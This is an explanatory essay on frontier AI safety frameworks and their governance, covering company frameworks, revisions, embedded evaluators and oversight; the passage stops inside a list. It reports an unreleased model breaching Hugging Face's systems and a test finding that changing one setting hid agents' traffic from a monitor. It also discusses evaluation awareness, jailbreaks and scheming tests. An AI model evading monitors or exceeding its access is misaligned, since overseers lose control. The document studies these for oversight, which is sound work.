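# Governing fast-moving AI: institutional designs and the open questions of frontier safety frameworks

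## What frontier safety frameworks are and why speed strains them

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The company names the dangerous abilities that concern it most, explains how it will test for them, and promises specific protections if a model has them. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind later added its Frontier Safety Framework.

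Most safety rules are based on past accidents, but companies wrote frontier safety frameworks for dangers they expected from future models, so they had little experience to draw on. The frameworks depend on tests of current models to show how close those dangers are, and on companies finishing their tests and protections before stronger models arrive. Rapid progress in AI makes both harder.

### One capability, from threat to release

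OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026 shows how the parts of a safety framework work together. The capability at issue was breaking into computer systems.

The process starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. Analysts may begin with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask what an AI model could contribute to it, or begin with the model's abilities and trace where these might lead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes both approaches in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The Forum considers frameworks most useful for harms that are severe, credible, and either sudden or irreversible, and for models that carry a heightened marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to that already posed by existing tools,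 such as search engines and competitors' models. Few harms meet these criteria. OpenAI, for example, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. For cyberattacks, the Forum worries that AI could help attackers hit several critical systems at once or sharply reduce the expertise an attack requires.

The company derives a capability threshold from the threat model, a stated level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of risk. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if,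 with no human help, it finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. That wording reflects the limits of what capability tests can establish. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the thinking behind these frameworks, explained the problem for biological weapons in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The decisive experiment would give novices an AI model and basic equipment, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Nobody can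 run that experiment, so testers mostly use much easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is very unlikely to manage the harder task, but if it does well, testers still don't know whether it is dangerous.

A reassuring test result holds only if testers brought out everything the model can do, an effort called elicitation. A model that looks harmless may perform far better with different prompts, further training or more tools, so weak elicitation can make it seem safer than it is.

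Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model. For Astra, OpenAI isolated its testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove its restrictions. Automated monitors read the model's written reasoning and triggered a security response to high-risk actions. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. These steps concern internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff and systems, which often begins well before public release.

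The last step is deciding whether to proceed. On September 3, four weeks after the warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this was its first model at the Critical cyber level. The company may therefore release a model that has crossed a threshold if it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Before the launch, OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* that it would first open the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers and later widen access for defensive work.

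This last judgment is the least precise part of the sequence because "sufficiently" has no numerical definition. Developers also disagree on the baseline. Some use a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons, for example, compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. Others count only what the model adds to the risks that exist at the time. The Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks to both approaches. A fixed baseline can hold back a careful company while its rivals continue, and a moving one allows "risk creep", in which each release looks harmless compared with the one before. In the Astra case, OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations behind the August warning, chose the safeguards and made the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the fuller frameworks of five leading companies,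 including OpenAI, still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

### Who has published a framework

Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The count was still twelve when Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the frameworks for *Silent Revision*. Most of the twelve published theirs after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish a framework; four more made the promise later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Minimax among the signatories that have not published one. No Chinese company is among the twelve,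 although the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, published a framework in 2025 for Chinese developers to adopt.

METR found measures against misuse in all twelve documents and security for model weights in eleven. Only nine contain capability thresholds, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to full elicitation. So a few companies promise safeguards without defining the level of danger that would call for more of them.

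Publishing a framework is no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53 has required one from large developers since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act contains a similar duty, and the European Union asks for one in the code of practice under its AI Act (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Some companies now keep two documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) that matches its practices to the California and EU rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its wider internal commitments.

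### Agreeing on a response without agreeing on a date

Frontier safety frameworks are based on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a given capability, given safeguards will be in place. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or keep it.

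The promise is attractive because people who disagree about timing can all sign it. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year expects to need the safeguards by then, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little besides testing. Neither has to persuade the other, which matters because forecasts are so polarized. The promise also helps companies plan, since one that expects the capability in two years can work backward and hire the security staff it will need. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary promises would serve as prototypes, so that regulators could later adopt what had worked.

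The bargain still leaves some disagreement about timing. The parties have to agree on whether the "if" has come true, and the tests described above seldom give a clear answer. They also need enough time between the warning and the danger to build the protections. Karnofsky noted that nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything, and that a solution could not be guaranteed by any particular date.

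His answer to both problems is a safety buffer, the gap between the capability level at which a company acts and the level at which it expects danger. The company strengthens its safeguards when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, without waiting for proof that a model has it. The buffer has to cover all the capability that models gain while the company tests, decides and builds its protections, plus an allowance for tests that understate what a model can do. If a company takes six months to prepare its safeguards, a buffer that covers three months of progress is too small even if every test is accurate.

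### Slow institutions and short-lived evidence

Lawyers and sociologists worried about the speed of technology long before frontier models existed. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that new technologies were developing ever faster while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked, regulations rigid and courts slow. Marchant expected that obsolete rules would govern some problems and that others would escape meaningful oversight altogether. Scholars call this mismatch between the speed of technology and the speed of law the pacing problem.

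A company can revise its own framework without waiting for a legislature. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, including a rewrite in February 2026, but Anthropic is the exception. Zhu found two or more labelled versions for only seven of the twelve companies. Company rules also go out of date. On August 18, 2026, with Astra still unreleased, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels in it. Most of the text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models, whose systems another unreleased OpenAI model had breached.) OpenAI was therefore revising its framework during the first real test of its highest cyber threshold.

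The Collingridge dilemma concerns knowledge as well as speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control early, when too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would face the early half of the dilemma, because the facts it needed would not exist yet. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct.

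If-then commitments are meant to escape this dilemma. A company promises early, while that is still easy, to act later, when it knows more. This works only if the warning comes before the technology is too entrenched for anyone to act on that warning.

Two separate difficulties follow, which discussions of AI governance often conflate. One is that institutions may act too slowly. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, was unable to verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though the tests existed and the institute was competent to run them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that outsiders had only the company's word that the safeguards worked.

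Evidence from current models also may not carry over to later ones. OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level for cyberattacks. Even if those assessments were sound, they could not establish Astra's risk level. Later models may also differ in ways that weaken the tests, for instance through evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change, and notes that most AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose models and address narrower systems.

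Slow institutions and weak evidence need different remedies. A regulator that can act within a day gains little from its speed if it relies on a wrong test result, and even a perfect forecast of danger is of little use to a company that cannot build its safeguards in time. Slow institutions increase the amount of progress the safety buffer must cover, while weak evidence increases the allowance it must include for error. A company that cannot reduce either amount has to stop earlier or accept more risk.

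People hold five competing views on which institutions could cope with fast-moving AI. The first is to rely on frameworks that companies revise themselves, since companies can do so fastest. The second is to place outside auditors and evaluators inside the companies. The third is to give governments standing powers to act, and the fourth is to slow AI development until safeguards catch up. The fifth puts less weight on forecasting danger and more on building a society that can withstand it. Supporters of these views disagree on four questions: whether anyone can predict future capabilities from today's models, what tests of a current model show about later danger, whether companies keep voluntary commitments that come to conflict with their interests, and how quickly companies and governments have moved so far.

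## The case for frameworks that companies revise themselves

The first argument for letting companies revise their own frameworks is that they know more about their models than outsiders do, and know it earlier. A developer tests a model before anyone outside can use it, and knows what it plans to build next. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met one of the highest thresholds in its own policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which says Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. Anyone who could test only released models would have had little basis for the same conclusion.

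Companies can also act quickly on what they learn. Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between April and July 2026, at intervals of four to six weeks. This speed matters most when a rule turns out to be bad, because a legislature might need years to undo the same mistake in law. Karnofsky's hope that voluntary promises would serve as prototypes for regulation depends on somebody trying out rules while the bad ones are still easy to undo.

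Good rules can also spread without a legislature. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the dates are at least consistent with it, since OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic did. Governments also deserve some credit, because most of the twelve companies published their frameworks only after the Seoul summit.

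Lawmakers then borrowed from the companies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group, describe the company frameworks as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. Anthropic pointed out that California's SB 53 made mandatory the kind of transparency that several developers had practised voluntarily.

### Nine versions in three years

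Anthropic's policy has the longest revision history of any framework, so it is the best place to see whether companies learn from their own rules. Version 1.0 sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with more capable models needing a higher level. Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials, as it explained in its 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*.

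Some of the early rules were exact. Anthropic had to test its models every three months, devote 1% of compute to elicitation and keep a sixfold safety buffer. The buffer was meant to ensure that a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) could grow sixfold without the model reaching the dangerous level.

Anthropic struggled to follow these rules. In a self-review published in October 2024 and still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, the testers had not tried to establish the sixfold buffer because no technique could predict it with confidence. Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the testing interval to six months. It also replaced tests fixed in advance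 with a duty to argue that a model was still far from the thresholds.

Supporters of company-led rules can point to the buffer. If a legislature had copied version 1.0 into law, developers would have been legally required to make a measurement that nobody knew how to make. But in the same episode, Anthropic missed its deadline and then gave itself a longer one. It said the short interval had pushed its staff to test often rather than thoroughly. That is plausible, but outsiders could do little to check it.

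Version 2.2 raises the same doubt more sharply. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third safety level (ASL-3), Anthropic decided that the level's security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a biological catastrophe would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get that access through a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's restrictions) than through a theft by an employee. This reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to start meeting it.

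The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the full sequence:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Introduces AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Drops fixed test procedures; lengthens the testing interval |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
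| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Exempts the ASL-3 security standard from stopping sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
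| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; limits who must see full Risk Reports |

Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026, with version 3.4 still the newest text.

The 2026 amendments both strengthened and weakened oversight. Version 3.2 gave real powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. Version 3.4 narrowed the group of employees entitled to a completely unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

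Version 3.4 also narrowed the AI research threshold to exclude cases where progress holds steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic excluded these cases because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones. Four months later, the company announced that it had reached the threshold, which suggests that it was not redefining the threshold to avoid ever reaching it.

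### How version 3.0 works

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and a table lists both for each dangerous capability.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it commits to itself is widest for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use it, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to complete some ambitious security research, keep and analyze logs of all critical development work, assess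 its models' behaviour, and get better at breaking its own safeguards. It can do all of this and still fall short of the level of safety it recommends. Its promises on chemical and biological weapons are firmer, because it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones.

Many of these plans come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals with target dates. Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot meet them. It keeps a dated log of the results (Anthropic, 2026), and the archive in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains the original wording of each former goal, so anyone can compare the results with the original goals.

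The clearest success is a system that automatically searches for ways past Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. The goal was to match everything found through the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find flaws, and Anthropic finished almost three months early. It compared the system with the best human submission on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

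Other goals fell behind schedule. In May, ten days before a study of extreme security measures was due, Anthropic postponed it to the end of September and moved the resources to other security work. It later judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this goal, although it had not focused on the physical security controls that the goal also mentioned. In October, 18 days after the deadline, it retired a goal about keeping its model Claude in line with the company's published constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic conceded that it had challenged its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The log makes these changes visible, which is an improvement over a policy that only describes intentions, but Anthropic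 still chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them.

The policy also requires a Risk Report, a public assessment of the overall risk from Anthropic's models, every three to six months. Each report covers all released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than earlier reports considered. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The report is normally approved by the chief executive and by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. Each report must also account for changed safeguards and missed Roadmap goals. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to the policy itself.

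Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers then see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticize the company freely as long as they protect confidential information. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand a review in other cases, though that review may stay private.

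### The dropped commitment to pause

The most controversial change in version 3.0 was the removal of the commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That public commitment implied that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were not ready.

Two narrower promises to delay remain, both only for models past the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their safety. In any other situation, it may pause but doesn't have to. It did so on November 30, 2026, when it paused the general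 release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was initially for six weeks, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. The higher safety levels also seemed to require measures that no company could take alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought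 this would undermine the policy's purpose. It also argued that a company that paused alone might let less careful rivals take the lead.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company that risks less by admitting danger may admit it sooner, and the November filing is at least compatible with that hope. The drawback is that the admission now obliges the company to do less.

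### Whether such a policy binds anyone

Critics object that a promise binds nobody if the company that made it can rewrite it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the new text has this problem even if it is never revised again, because Anthropic promises to make good arguments for the safety of its models and also decides which arguments are good. He concludes that the company could keep all its commitments and still face almost no meaningful limit on which models it releases.

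The strength of the objection depends partly on what a company must do to change its rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The policy does not limit the reasons for a change. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a record of what changed, no later than the day it takes effect.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, an internal Safety Advisory Group is the first to review any proposed change to the framework. The group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI promises to check at least once a year that the framework is still sufficient. The company may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections.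 In that case it must say so publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the competitor.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework likewise provides for a review at least once a year, or sooner if the company has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it. The framework is less specific about who must approve a change.

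All three companies make the final decision internally, and none promises outsiders a chance to object before new rules take effect. SB 53 adds a modest check by requiring a developer that materially changes its legally required framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic meets the law through a separate compliance document, so this duty does not cover its voluntary policy.

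Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts part of the objection. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the old policy never irrevocably bound Anthropic, because the company could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought otherwise, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that. He also thinks that some of the requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Karnofsky is defending a change he had spent about a year pushing for, but the old text supports his main point. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this to any case in which a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds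 without equivalent safeguards.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but changed their minds after reading it more closely. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, which by its own reasoning would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the commitment and explain why. They think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports partly make up for the loss of the commitment.

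Their defence is weaker than it may look, because it rests on doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old rules. They also recognize that, even if the old commitment was conditional, deploying a model in open breach of it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They do not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits unacceptable risk while justifying deployment. They point out that Anthropic used to begin from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not follow, whereas it now begins from weaker ones and raises them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

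Some of their criticisms concern promises that Anthropic could make on its own. For example, it could guarantee minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or require the board to approve every model above a certain capability. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* has since proposed giving governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, and in November Amodei called for legislation that would include limits on the speed of AI development.

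Williams and Freund still worry about self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. The conditions for compulsory outside review are so narrow that even the November announcement did not clearly meet them, because it concerned models that Anthropic expected to build. The company's explanation is that no well-established organizations exist to do such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by committing now to work with them, which would show prospective reviewers that demand exists.

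## The case for outside auditors and evaluators inside the companies

Williams and Freund wanted Anthropic to show prospective reviewers that there was demand for their work. The company did so in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed it to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. The commitment was the first step of a wider plan to slow AI development. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

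People who favour private oversight agree that companies know their own models best, but don't think a company should be the only judge of them. They also doubt that a public agency could keep up. An agency must follow civil-service rules on hiring and pay, while a nonprofit or a firm can recruit specialists quickly and retrain them when the models change. METR's record gives this some support. Its staff were working inside Anthropic by October 15, about a month after Amodei's promise, and on November 5 METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

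Evaluators inside a company can also find problems that the company does not know about and so could not have disclosed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from monitoring. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably not have noticed this.

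Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, points out that outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release, when its developer may have been using it internally for some time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the Hugging Face breach as an example. The trouble arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it.

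### Three ways to organize private oversight

The most familiar design is a periodic compliance audit, in which an outside firm checks, perhaps once a year, whether the company did what it had promised or what the law required. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois' SB 315, whose text requires large developers to hire a third party for such an audit every year. Fixed dates make audits easy to plan and their results easy to compare across years, but they also give the company time to prepare, and nobody examines what changes between audits. An auditor who checked Anthropic's conduct in 2026 against its Responsible Scaling Policy would have had to apply six successive versions of it. A compliance audit is also limited by the quality of the rules it checks against.

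Embedded evaluators work inside a company permanently instead of visiting. Supporters model the idea on the resident examiners whom US regulators keep inside the largest banks, and on nuclear power, where at least two government inspectors work at each plant. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to test a company's systems directly, question its staff and read its internal records, so that they can check each kind of evidence against the others. If a document describes a monitor as reliable, the evaluator can attack the monitor and ask the engineers where they think it is weak. Charnock and colleagues also recommend detailed public reports at least every three months and a way to take unresolved concerns to the board. The main drawback is that evaluators who share an office with the staff for years may come to see things as the staff do. Rotating evaluators helps, but each newcomer has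 to learn the company's systems from scratch.

Private evaluators lack the authority that bank examiners have. Examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot make them leave, whereas a private evaluator needs the AI company's permission to be there.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a "regulatory market" that would supply some of the missing authority. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators that show they can achieve it. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper or less intrusive ways to reach the outcome, while the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short. Officials would not have to master the details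 of each new generation of models.

That division of labour works best where failures are common enough to count. An official could compare two regulators of driverless cars by their clients' crash rates. The disasters that frontier safety frameworks address have mostly never happened, so a lax regulator and a strict one might show the same perfect record for years. Regulators would also have very few clients. Only twelve companies have published frameworks, and a regulator might lose much of its income if one of the largest left, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

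In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which would have put a version of this idea into law. As introduced, the bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 did so under private agreements with the companies instead.

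### What the evaluators of 2026 may see and publish

METR's access to Anthropic grew in stages. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts of its own report, with and without redactions. By the time of METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered a February 2026 report, METR had also seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer working from such documents and answers has to take many of them on trust.

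Since October 2026, six METR employees have had Anthropic equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei had promised permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is also working with Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators and is in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

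Anthropic's right to redact substantially limited the evidence published in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but it could justify removing a lot of material. Amodei had proposed limiting redactions to material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to third parties. Those limits could still allow many redactions, because much of what happens inside an AI company is commercially sensitive.

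METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. But they cannot weigh the redacted evidence themselves, which matters because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

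METR did disagree with its host in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's filing about its AI research threshold came five days after the review, though the review may not have prompted it, since the filing concerned future models.

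Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei in September with his own pledge of employee-level access. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

The four assessors have different jobs. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards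 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the fullest accounts of the terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the scope of METR's and Goodfire's work, along with Apollo's publication terms.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Staff and time | Access | Publication | What OpenAI may withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
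| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems | Two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests; transcripts; safety case documents | One report, covering released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
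| METR | Two assessments, the second only provisionally agreed | Saved versions, transcripts and misbehaviour records from one training run | Its own findings | Confidential information |
| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | The internals of models | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging restriction, because the chance to examine models before release was one of the main arguments for placing evaluators inside the company. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the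 company will read them even if the public can't.

Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that refusal limits the conclusions.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks the evaluators are well chosen and the investigations worth having. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

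### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. "Super intelligence" is simply the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four commitments:

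- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems unintentionally.
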